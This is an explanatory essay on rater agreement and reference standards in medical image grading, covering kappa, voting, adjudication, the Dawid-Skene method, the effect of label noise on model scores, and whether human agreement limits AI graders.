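Two readers disagree partly because of slips that either might not repeat on another day. Having the same person read the scans again shows how large these slips are. In *Image Quality of 1.5 T MRI Using Dual‐Type Deep Learning Reconstruction* (2026), three readers rated the quality of pancreas scans. For image noise, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.92 within a reader and 0.62 across the three. This kappa behaves like an intraclass correlation, so the figures can be treated roughly as shares of variance. Slips then account for 8% of the variance and all disagreement for 38%, so slips make up only about a fifth of the disagreement. The rest comes from stable differences in how the readers judge a scan, which rereading by the same person would not remove.

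Doctors' inconsistency with themselves accounted for more of the disagreement in *Ultrasound-based deep learning model as an assistant* (2025). Six doctors classified ovarian tumours as benign or malignant, with an average kappa of 0.75 within doctors and 0.61 between them. By the same calculation, nearly two-thirds of the disagreement came from this inconsistency. This estimate is looser because the study used Cohen's kappa within doctors and Fleiss' kappa between them.

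The time between readings also affects how often readers agree with themselves. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026), pathologists judged whether the level of a protein in 15 tumour samples passed two cut-offs, and repeated the task on a second day. Kappa was 0.87 and 0.83 for the two cut-offs. Some pathologists may have remembered their first answers, since there were few samples and the gap was short. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an earlier study in which pathologists reread the same breast biopsies after six months. They repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypia, a benign condition in which some cells look abnormal.

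A reader can be very consistent and still be wrong. In *Narrow Band Imaging by Novice Raters After Short Training* (Zotti, Rupel and colleagues, 2026), ten dental students attended a two-hour lecture on grading mouth lesions by their blood vessels, then graded photographs of 90 lesions twice, four weeks apart. Linear weighted kappa averaged 0.46 between a student's two readings, but only 0.08 and 0.09 between the students' grades and the biopsy results. The most consistent student had a kappa of 0.80 between the two readings, but only 0.07 and 0.05 with the biopsies. The students were beginners, so these figures are weak evidence about trained readers. The study also doesn't report how well its expert's grades matched the biopsies, so it is unclear how well anyone could have predicted the biopsy results from the photographs.

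### Why readers differ

Expertise had a clear effect in the prostate study, where all four pathologists graded the same biopsies. *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes* (2026) found a similar pattern when four readers rated foot X-rays for bone infection on a five-point scale. Quadratic weighted kappa between pairs of readers ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 and was highest for the two radiologists. But readers with the same specialty can still disagree. In *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* (2026), three root-canal specialists graded lesions around the roots of teeth, with pairwise kappas of 0.65, 0.51 and 0.31. One pair differed by two grades on 17% of the lesions. All seven readers in the Castleman study specialized in blood and lymph node disease, yet six of them scored 0.52 or lower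 against the consensus.

Shared training improves agreement, though perhaps not by much. In *Background parenchymal enhancement in ultrafast MRI*, Yamaguchi, Ichinohe and colleagues (2026) had a trainee radiologist and a breast specialist grade background enhancement in 220 patients at three times after contrast injection. The two readers then reviewed typical cases together over six months and graded the patients again. Weighted kappa rose from 0.61–0.67 to 0.70–0.72. The trainee had been mistaking blood vessels and artefacts for enhancement, and gave lower grades after the training. Training is therefore a plausible cause of the improvement, but no reader repeated the task without training, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The paper also cites an earlier study in which kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.48 after training but remained low.

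Training can't fully remove disagreement when the boundary between grades is vague. The readers of the pancreas scans reached a kappa of 0.62 for noise but only 0.10 for "texture naturalness", which is hard to define. In Castleman disease, the features vary continuously and differ from one part of a lymph node to another, so the line between mild and moderate is partly arbitrary. That line still matters to patients, because the diagnostic criteria for one form of the disease require at least one of two features to reach grade 2.

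Readers can also set the boundary between two grades in different places and be equally accurate overall. The three radiologists who graded fatty liver were all 86% or 87% accurate at detecting it, but they differed considerably in how many cases they missed and how many healthy livers they flagged. A reader who flags disease readily and one who flags it reluctantly can make the same number of mistakes and still disagree often, because their mistakes fall on different patients.

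Using fewer grades can improve agreement, but only if readers can tell the remaining grades apart. In *Delayed convergence of iterative reconstruction in dopamine transporter SPECT with multiple-pinhole collimators*, readers scored brain scans on a six-step scale with moderate agreement. Agreement became almost perfect when the researchers merged the same scores into two categories, normal and reduced. But when Groen and colleagues merged DCIS grades 1 and 2, alpha stayed at 0.34.

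Agreement also depends on image quality. The brain-scan readers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 with one setting of the image-reconstruction software and 0.47 with another. The two centres in Avram and colleagues' study reached 0.65 on a set that excluded poor scans and scans of eyes with other diseases of the central retina, so agreement in an ordinary clinic would probably be lower. A large disagreement can also come from a problem with the item rather than a reader's mistake. Wetstein and colleagues examined ten lesions that one reader had graded 1 and another 3, counting their AI model as a reader. All ten were tiny, two were loose fragments of tissue that should not have been in the dataset, and five were possibly not DCIS.

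Rare findings and the mix of cases also lowered the coefficients in both DCIS studies. In the study by Wetstein and colleagues, two of the three readers gave grade 2 to 69% and 75% of the 1,001 lesions. They both chose grade 2 for 563 lesions, but chance would have produced about 519 such matches, and their kappa was only 0.42. In the study by Groen and colleagues, the majority of raters gave about 92% of the randomly sampled patients the lower grade for mitotic activity (how many cells are dividing). Raters agreed on this feature 78.5% of the time, with an alpha of 0.24 and an AC2 of 0.70.

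The mix of cases may also explain part of the gap between agreement on DCIS lesions and on patients. Grade 2 made up 64% of lesions but only 48% of patients. Wetstein and colleagues also gave each patient the highest grade among her lesions (about 20 on average), so two readers could differ on most lesions and still agree on the patient. The higher patient-level figures are also uncertain because there were only 50 patients, and the 95% interval for one pair of readers starts at 0.40. A doctor needs the patient's grade to choose a treatment, but a model trained on images of single lesions, as theirs was, learns from the less reliable lesion grades.

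### When agreement reflects a shared habit

Similar readers may agree because they share habits as well as skill. The kappa of 0.89 between the two urological pathologists could reflect either, since the study compared their grades only with other pathologists' grades. Likewise, the one Castleman reader who scored 0.95 against the consensus may be the most accurate of the seven, or may just set the boundaries between grades where the two reference experts do.

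Readers can agree because they share an error. Before training in the MRI study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the trainee agreed better with a general radiologist of 28 years' experience than either did with the breast specialist. The trainee and the generalist both tended to grade higher than the specialist, apparently because they counted blood vessels as enhancement. Agreement alone would have made the specialist look like the weakest of the three readers.

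AI assistance can create the same problem. Agreement among the five mammogram radiologists rose to 0.82 when they had AI support. Di Grezia and colleagues correctly describe this as better reproducibility, but radiologists who see the same suggestion will agree more even when it is wrong. The model was also trained on the consensus of those same five radiologists, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence that the grades are right.

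The figure of 0.65 between the two retinal centres is more informative than a similar figure from colleagues in one department would be, because readers from different centres are less likely to share habits. But both centres applied the same published definition of atrophy, so any flaw in that definition would affect them equally.

### Checking grades against later disease

Researchers can check DCIS grades, like retinopathy grades, against what happens to patients later. Groen and colleagues followed the women in their study for a median of 11 years and assigned each the grade that most of her raters had chosen. Among women who had breast-conserving surgery without radiotherapy, those with grade 3 developed invasive cancer in the same breast at 2.6 times the rate of those with grade 1 or 2 (95% interval 1.35 to 5.14). The majority grade therefore helped predict invasive cancer in these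 women, even though individual raters agreed poorly.

This result supports the majority grade more than it supports any one pathologist's grade. If the Spearman-Brown formula held roughly for majority votes, a single-rater reliability of 0.34 would rise to about 0.88 with 14 raters, but a patient usually gets far fewer opinions. Groen and colleagues could not test how well individual raters' grades predicted cancer because each rater saw a different set of slides. Random errors in a single grade would probably weaken its link to cancer.

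The features that raters agreed on most were also not the best predictors. Agreement was highest on whether calcium deposits were present, with an alpha of 0.49, but Groen and colleagues did not link this feature to later cancer. They did link mitotic activity to later cancer, despite its alpha of 0.24, although it added nothing once the analysis included grade and growth pattern. Keeping only the features with high agreement would have excluded mitotic activity, even though it was useful.

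Other evidence on DCIS grade is less favourable. Rohan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicopathologic characteristics of ductal carcinoma in situ*, compared 497 American women who later developed invasive cancer with 959 similar women who had not. The odds of later cancer were, if anything, slightly lower for grade 3 than for grade 1 (odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.16). The two studies conflict less than these results suggest, because Rohan and colleagues counted cancer in either breast and only about one in six of their women had breast-conserving surgery alone. Among women who also had radiotherapy, Groen and colleagues found no link with grade either. But when Rohan and colleagues counted only cancer in the same breast, the odds were again lower for grade 3, and they report no strong association with grade among women who had surgery alone. The study by Groen and colleagues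 is the better test of the scale, because it averaged out much of the raters' error and analysed the treatments separately, but its finding needs to be replicated.

Treatment complicates checking grades against outcomes. If doctors treat high-grade disease more aggressively and the treatment works, an accurate grade can appear to have no predictive value. Neither study assigned treatment at random, so the women who had no radiotherapy may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their risk. The clearest test would follow untreated patients, as in the retinopathy research described earlier, but doctors can rarely justify withholding treatment for a suspected cancer to test a grade.

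## How should several readings be combined into one reference grade?

Patients' later health rarely shows which grade was right, so most studies build their reference standard from the readings themselves. They can use one reader's grade, a majority vote or a grade reached through discussion (adjudication). They can also send disagreements to a senior arbitrator, or estimate how often each reader errs and weight the votes accordingly.

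Practice varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence behind 36 AI products for eye images that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved. Of the 167 datasets used to test the products' accuracy, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The studies didn't specify the number for the remaining third. When graders disagreed, some studies used a vote or a discussion, and others asked a senior clinician to decide.

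Some studies with a single grader reviewed only the images on which the AI and the grader disagreed. This can reclassify an apparent AI error as correct, but never the reverse, and it misses every error that the AI and the grader share. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of a nationwide screening programme, had a similar weakness because it counted a grade as correct if the algorithm and the local grader agreed on it, unless specialists had adjudicated the image.

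### When a vote helps

Suppose three readers decide whether an eye has retinopathy. Each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of eyes, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such readers, the majority would be right on 94.2%.

This calculation fails when readers share errors. Suppose that on 10% of images, every reader mistakes a speck of dust on the camera lens for a lesion. If each reader is still right on 80% of all images, a majority vote of three is right on 86.9%. Adding more readers cannot raise that figure above 90%.

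Voting can even reduce accuracy when some images are much harder than others. Suppose every reader is always right on two-thirds of the images, but the rest contain a faint lesion that each reader spots only 40% of the time. Each reader is again right 80% of the time overall. At least two of the three readers spot the faint lesion only 35% of the time, so the majority vote is right on 78.4% of all images, slightly less often than a single reader. These readers share no habits or training, and their errors coincide only because the same images are hard for everyone.

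Three readers using an ordinal scale may choose three different grades. There is then no majority grade, but there is still a median, and when at least two of the three readers agree, the median is the grade they chose. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* used the median of two or three graders. But the median doesn't show how much the readers disagreed, since it is "moderate" whether all three chose moderate or they chose mild, moderate and severe.

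### A senior reader as arbitrator

For a yes-or-no question, a senior reader who arbitrates between two colleagues is in effect a third voter who reads only the disputed images. If the first two readers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they are both right on 64% of images and disagree on 32%. An arbitrator who is right 90% of the time brings the final grade to 64% + 0.9 × 32% = 92.8% correct. That is better than the arbitrator would do alone, and the arbitrator reads only about a third of the images. However, the arbitrator never sees the 4% of images that both colleagues got wrong.

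On a scale with more than two grades, an arbitrator can also choose a grade that neither reader gave. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, senior retinal consultants settled discrepancies on the five-step scale. Walter and Irwig (1988) warn in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that treating the senior reader as infallible biases the error rates calculated for everyone else. If the senior reader misgrades 10% of images, a junior reader who never errs will appear to misgrade 10%.

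*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared three of these methods on photographs of 129 eyes. Readers with over ten years' experience graded the eyes singly, by majority vote, and in pairs with a senior reader to resolve differences. The team repeated each method to test its repeatability. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for all three methods and highest for the majority vote, but the vote left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two. If those were the difficult eyes, leaving them out could have raised the vote's kappa. The team recommends paired reading with a senior adjudicator as the gold standard. This seems sensible if missing grades are a serious problem, but the experiment did not test whether the grades were correct.

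### What discussion adds to a vote

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a Google study, compared the majority vote of three retina specialists with the grades they reached after discussion. The specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs from the screening network EyePACS, then reviewed every photograph on which they had disagreed, partly in live sessions, until they settled on one grade.

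After adjudication, 210 of the 1,813 gradable photographs showed moderate or worse retinopathy, the level at which screening programmes refer patients. Each specialist had caught between 74% and 82% of these. By majority vote, they had caught 88.1% and missed 25, and the vote for 22 of those 25 had been "no retinopathy".

Adjudication raised the grades of 97 photographs and lowered those of 16. Yet the voted and adjudicated grades had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.91, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. No change was larger than two steps, and quadratic weights penalise differences that small only lightly.

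If the specialists had missed cases independently, at their individual rates, a vote would have caught about 87% of the cases. The observed 88.1% is close to that, but it doesn't show that their errors were independent, because the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. Any disease that all three missed still counts as absent.

Three ophthalmologists also graded the photographs. Their majority vote missed 34 of the 210 cases, and a vote among all six readers missed 32, seven more than the specialists' vote. This isn't a clean test of larger votes, because six readers can tie and the specialists had the advantage of a reference standard that was developed from their own grades. Still, doubling the number of readers did not recover the missed cases that the discussion had found.

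A specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' vote and the adjudicated grade. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Image artefacts accounted for 20%, and in most of these the ophthalmologists had given too high a grade. Krause and colleagues note that dust and lens defects produce the same artefact in many images. In another 16%, the two groups disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can decide between mild and moderate. A vote handles such errors badly, because most readers miss a faint lesion and most may mistake a convincing artefact for a real lesion.

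The choice of reference standard also affected how much a model seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their retinopathy model by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

| Version of the model | AUC against the specialists' vote | AUC against the adjudicated grades |
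|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with higher image resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The total improvement was 0.044 against the adjudicated grades and 0.034 against the vote. The difference was larger for mild or worse disease, where higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades but by only about 0.01 against the vote. This is probably because a microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less at the original resolution. Higher resolution helps the model detect it, but if the voted grade does not reflect it, the correct detection counts as an error. For moderate or worse disease, however, the gain from resolution alone was larger against the vote (0.026, compared with 0.018 against the adjudicated grades).

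Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so the team adjudicated just 3,737 photographs for development, equal to about 0.2% of the training set, and used them only to choose settings such as the resolution. Krause and colleagues credit this set with substantial improvements in the model. That is plausible, but they also enlarged the training data and changed the model's architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adjudicated photographs contributed.

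### The truth or the most persuasive reader?

Readers may settle on a grade because the evidence convinced them or because they deferred to a confident colleague. In the study by Krause and colleagues, one specialist's original grades had a kappa of 0.91 with the adjudicated grades, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the other two. We can't tell from these figures whether that specialist was the most accurate of the three or the most persuasive.

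The causes of disagreement are somewhat reassuring, because a reader who has found a microaneurysm can point to it and the others can look again. But pointing doesn't settle where one grade ends and the next begins. The specialists initially disagreed, for example, about whether numerous haemorrhages near the centre of the retina meant moderate or severe disease. They resolved many such cases by agreeing on definitions that were more precise and stricter than those they used in everyday practice. The adjudicated grade in these cases follows a rule the panel made, and another panel might have made a different one.

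*Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different panels reach the same grades. Five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel worked in person, and the other four worked remotely, reviewing disputed images in turn until they agreed. Two of the remote panels used a rubric based on individual signs of disease. Agreement with the in-person panel, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.948 and 0.943 for the remote panels without the rubric, and 0.921 and 0.963 for those with it. The rubric didn't clearly change the grades, but it helped panels agree in fewer rounds.

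If persuasive individuals had determined many of the grades, panels with different members should have disagreed more than they did. The remote readers also worked at separate times, which probably weakened the influence of any forceful speaker. The study is therefore good evidence that adjudication by retina specialists is repeatable, though all five panels could make the same mistakes. Clinically important differences are also possible at a kappa of 0.92 to 0.96, since the earlier study had a kappa of 0.91 despite 25 missed cases.

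Breast screening allows a stronger check because biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. The trade publication Health Imaging describes a five-year review of Ireland's screening programme, in which up to five clinicians met to discuss readings that disagreed. The meetings led to fewer missed cancers and fewer women recalled for further tests. Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening*, reports similar findings from a study of a second reader combined with either a third reader or a consensus process. In that study, the benefit of discussion is hard to separate from that of the extra reader, and the researchers caution that some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm. Even so, both results suggest that resolving disagreements brings decisions closer to the truth, since readers merely persuading one another would not reduce both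 missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

Readers should grade alone before they discuss their grades. According to *Simple steps for improving multiple-reader studies in radiology*, 13 of 29 multiple-reader studies published in 1995 relied entirely on "consensus reading", in which readers interpret images together. Such a study has no independent grades for measuring agreement, and the first reader to speak can influence the others. Independent grades also record which items may have more than one reasonable grade.

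### Estimating each rater's errors

A vote gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how accurate each rater is without knowing any of the true grades. Their data came from anaesthetists who had rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The method has four steps:

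1. Guess the true grade of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each rater. The table gives, for each true grade, how often the rater chose each possible grade.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each grade for every item, giving more weight to the raters who appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

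*DAiSEE* (2016) used this procedure to label video clips for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, each on a scale from very low to very high. According to the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the Dawid-Skene model is among the most influential in crowdsourcing.

The calculation in step 3 multiplies probabilities. For each possible true grade k, one takes the share of items with that grade, πₖ, and multiplies it by each rater's probability of giving the grade they gave if k were true:

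P(true grade is k) ∝ πₖ × P(rater 1's grade | k) × P(rater 2's grade | k) × …

Suppose an eye's true grade is either mild or moderate, and the two grades are equally common. A rater who is right 90% of the time says "moderate", and two raters who are each right 60% of the time say "mild".

| If the true grade is | Accurate rater says "moderate" | Second rater says "mild" | Third rater says "mild" | Product |
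|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.144 |
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.036 |

The probability of "moderate" is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority said "mild". This calculation amounts to a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out. Six of the weaker raters would all have to say "mild" to outweigh the accurate one. How common each grade is also matters. If mild eyes were four times as common as moderate ones, the same three ratings would make the two grades equally likely.

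Walter and Irwig apply the same model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists judged whether each man had thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The model's estimates were that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the three readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases. It also put the second reader's false alarms at 3.5% of healthy men, against about 1% for each of the others. These estimates imply the following probabilities:

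| Who reported thickening | Men | Majority verdict | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three readers | 34 | Yes | Over 99% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 99% |
| Reader 2 and one other | 23 | Yes | 95% |
| Reader 1 only, or reader 3 only | 44 | No | 27% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | No | 6% |
| No one | 1,513 | No | 0.1% |

A majority vote treats the 44 men in the fourth row and the 59 in the fifth as equally healthy. The model separates them because a lone report from reader 1 or 3 is less likely to be a false alarm. It also estimates more disease than the vote (5.4% against 4.5%), since some lone reports are probably correct. The estimates are imprecise. The standard error of reader 2's miss rate is 17 percentage points, so we can't conclude from these data that reader 2 misses more cases than the others.

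### When agreement misleads the model

The method has no answer key, so it infers accuracy from agreement among raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the assumptions that make it work: each rater behaves the same way throughout, raters err independently given the true grade, and a rater's response depends on the item only through its true grade. Under the last assumption, a borderline moderate eye is no harder to grade than an obvious one.

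The last two assumptions often fail. Walter and Irwig note that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients, and that borderline cases are harder for everyone. Both problems make raters agree more often than the model predicts, so it underestimates their error rates. Walter and Irwig also raise the possibility that reader 2 looks less accurate in the X-ray study only because readers 1 and 3 share errors.

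The estimates can be far off in extreme cases. Suppose one rater is right on 80% of items, and two others are right on 70% but always give the same answer as each other. If there are two equally common grades and the first rater's errors are independent of the pair's, the first rater agrees with the pair on 62% of items. The Dawid-Skene method then estimates that the pair is right 100% of the time and the first rater 62%. Its final grades are the pair's grades, which are right only 70% of the time. A majority vote would give the same grades but wouldn't label them as certain. Something similar could have happened with the breast MRI readers described earlier, where the trainee and the generalist made the same mistake and the specialist disagreed with them.

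With three raters and two grades, the model has seven unknowns and only seven independent counts to fit, so the data can't be used to test its assumptions. A fourth rater makes a test possible, though Walter and Irwig warn that the test may often fail to detect a violation.

Longer scales need more data because the model treats grades as unordered names, so each rater's error table has 20 unknowns on a five-step scale. For the original anaesthetists, the model had to estimate 63 quantities from ratings of only 45 patients. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) report in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the original procedure often returns implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time. It also offers a simpler model in which all of a rater's wrong grades are equally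 likely, but that suits ordinal scales poorly because raters confuse neighbouring grades more often than distant ones. A Rasch model can also reduce the number of unknowns by describing each rater with a single level of severity.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the Dawid-Skene model a simplified version of reality that has still proved very useful. The model is most useful when many raters of uneven quality work separately, as in crowdsourcing, and riskier with three specialists from one department.

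A team can reduce the risk by adjudicating a sample of items and using the adjudicated grades to count each rater's errors. In the extreme example, accurate adjudication would show that the pair is right only 70% of the time, but the formula would still count their identical answers as two independent votes. If the first rater said "moderate" and the pair said "mild", the formula would give "moderate" a probability of 42%. Counting the pair once gives the correct figure of 63%. The team therefore also needs to check the sample for raters who make the same mistakes on the same items.

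## What do imperfect test labels do to a measured score, and is human agreement a ceiling?

Even adjudicated grades contain some mistakes, and these affect the score of any model that developers test against them. Suppose a model sorts photographs into healthy and diseased and is right on a share a of them, while the test labels are wrong at random on a share e. The model's answer matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. So:

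measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 85%. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 81.5% and 78%, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5. With two possible labels, a model with true accuracy a scores e + a(1 − 2e), where e is the share of labels that are wrong. Random label error therefore multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e, here 0.7, but leaves the models in the same order. With more grades, a model's wrong answer matches a wrong label less often, so the gap shrinks less. On a five-step scale whose wrong grades fall evenly on the other four steps, the same 5-point gap shrinks to about 4.1 points.

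Label error also widens confidence intervals. On 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 points. With 15% of labels wrong, the interval around its measured score is ±2.4 points. Each point of measured score corresponds to 1/0.7 points of true accuracy, so the interval for true accuracy is ±3.4 points. A developer would need about 6.5 times as many photographs to restore the original precision, even if they knew the error rate exactly.

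Comparing two models on the same photographs requires fewer photographs, because only those on which the models differ affect the comparison, and wrong labels don't change how many of those there are. Suppose the two models above differ on 90 of the 1,000 photographs, and the better one is right on 70 of these. It leads by 50 photographs with correct labels and by about 35 with noisy ones. The margin of error is about 18 in both cases. Using roughly twice as many photographs would make up for the smaller lead.

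### Rare findings and one-sided errors

When a finding is rare, even a low rate of label errors can distort a score badly. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture and 2% of the labels are wrong at random, the labels miss one fracture and include 19 that don't exist. A perfect model then has a measured accuracy of 98%, but it appears to catch only 49 of the 68 labeled fractures, or 72%.

Real labelling errors often run in one direction. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two panels of radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. Agreement (alpha) between single readers ranged from 0.18 for nodules to 0.51 for fractures and enlarged hearts. When one reader spotted a fracture, the rest of the panel nearly always accepted it after discussion, so most errors on fractures were misses.

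Suppose a majority vote misses 10 subtle fractures out of 50 and reports no false ones. Scored against this vote, a perfect model appears to raise 10 false alarms, while a model that finds only the 40 obvious fractures gets a perfect score. These errors rank the worse model higher, which random errors would not do on average. The higher-resolution retinopathy model in the Google study described earlier probably lost points against the voted grades in the same way.

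### The matching rule for correlations

For numerical scores, random error in the reference reduces a correlation by the square root of the reference's reliability:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If a grader's scores correlate at 0.9 with true quality, they will correlate at 0.9 × √0.6 = 0.70 with the scores of a rater whose reliability is 0.6. A perfect grader's scores would correlate at 0.77 with that rater's.

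Averaging several raters' grades raises a grader's measured correlation with them, even if the grader hasn't changed. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of four such raters has a reliability of 0.86, and the same grader's correlation with that mean is 0.83. A study should therefore not compare a grader's correlation with a panel average against the correlation between two individuals. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses individuals on both sides of the comparison, reporting a correlation for the quality of answers to questions about culture of 0.418 between single AI graders and single people, and 0.474 between two people.

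### Is agreement between people a ceiling?

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, could not find a source for the common assumption that no model can agree with people more than people agree with each other. They found six papers that stated it without a citation, and a professional literature search service found no source either. The assumption is intuitive, since one can hardly expect a computer to do better on questions that experts can't settle, and it was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016).

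Human agreement is not a ceiling, because a grader can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time on a two-way question and err independently. They are both right on 72.25% of items and both wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. A perfect grader would agree with each of them on 85%, because only the rater makes errors in that comparison. Likewise, the raters with a reliability of 0.6 correlate at 0.6 with each other but at 0.77 with a perfect grader.

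Real systems have passed the supposed ceiling too. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 such systems in six papers, though not all are impressive. One paper compared its lie detector with people whose kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. A better example comes from *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, in which software and three people assigned diagnosis codes to medical records. On the test set, the software matched the first person's codes with an F-score (a measure of overlap between two sets of codes) of 79, compared with 76 and 67 for the other two people.

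Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran simulations to find out when a model can agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. In the simplest one, two simulated raters labelled items with some randomness, and a model trained on their labels always chose the likelier answer. Average kappa was 0.35 between the model and a rater, and 0.16 between the raters. They then varied the raters' consistency, gave them different thresholds, hid some relevant information from the model and made its answers noisy. The model still agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other in 46 of 54 settings. It fell short only when it lacked information that the raters used. Richie and colleagues suspect that most older models lacked such information, which would help explain why human agreement looked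 like a ceiling.

Human agreement is a real ceiling in one case, when raters are always right on easy items and pick between two grades at random on the rest. A perfect grader then matches a rater on all the easy items and half of the others, just as often as a second rater would. If most raters get some items wrong, a perfect grader can agree with them less often than they agree with each other.

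### What "as good as a person" means

Developers still use human agreement as the target for AI graders. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders against a "human-level" kappa of 0.801, the average agreement between people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that its grader agreed with people on 86.7% of yes-or-no labels, while people agreed with each other on 88.9%. If errors are independent and equally common for both answers, the people were right about 94% of the time and the grader about 92%. These similar rates are good evidence that the grader could replace one of the raters. The grader could still improve, since a perfect one would have matched the raters 94% of the time.

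When people agree poorly with each other, an AI grader can agree with them as well as they agree among themselves and still be a poor measure of quality. In Morabito, McDonald and colleagues' *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI grader's scores for work that people had produced with chatbots correlated with human scores at 0.301, about the same as the 0.298 correlation between human scores. By the square-root rule, both the grader and a typical person would correlate with true quality at only about 0.55.

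The comparison can also unfairly favour the grader. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) measured how well its AI graders agreed with the combined labels of five experts, then compared that with how well pairs of experts agreed with each other. Combined labels can be easier to match than one expert's labels. If each expert is right 85% of the time and errs independently, a majority of five is right 97% of the time, and a grader that is right only 76% of the time will match that majority as often as two experts match each other. The paper's conclusion probably still holds, because the paper also reports kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 between the graders and individual experts, close to the range of kappas between experts.

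### Matching the raters without being right

A model can also match its raters closely because it makes the same mistakes. In the earlier example, dust on the lens misled every reader on 10% of images. Suppose the reference labels contain only those errors. Two models are each right on 97% of the clean images, but one is right on every dusty image and the other is wrong on every one. The first has a true accuracy of 97.3% but scores 87.3% against the labels, and the second has those two figures reversed.

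*Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking* shows that raters can agree well above chance while being no more accurate than chance. Non-experts judged whether a case looked more like an ill example or a healthy one. Their alpha was about 0.6, which would imply about 89% accuracy if they had erred independently, but only 437 of their 870 choices (50%) were correct.

Models can learn labellers' habits from training labels. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that the usual agreement between experts, 82% to 88%, did not limit models on one collection of brain-wave recordings, because the labels came from a single team whose judgement a model can learn to replicate. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, warns that a classifier that beats a reasonable model of a human may just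 have learned the noise in the dataset.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use agreement to bound the accuracy of raters and models. The average rater's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between raters, provided that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. A model's agreement with the human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, but only if, where the labels are wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. If the model's lower bound exceeds the raters' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average rater. Xu and colleagues conclude that several language classifiers probably pass this test. However, the model fooled by dust violates the second condition, and agreement figures alone can't show whether that condition holds.

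### What 71% agreement means in GDPval

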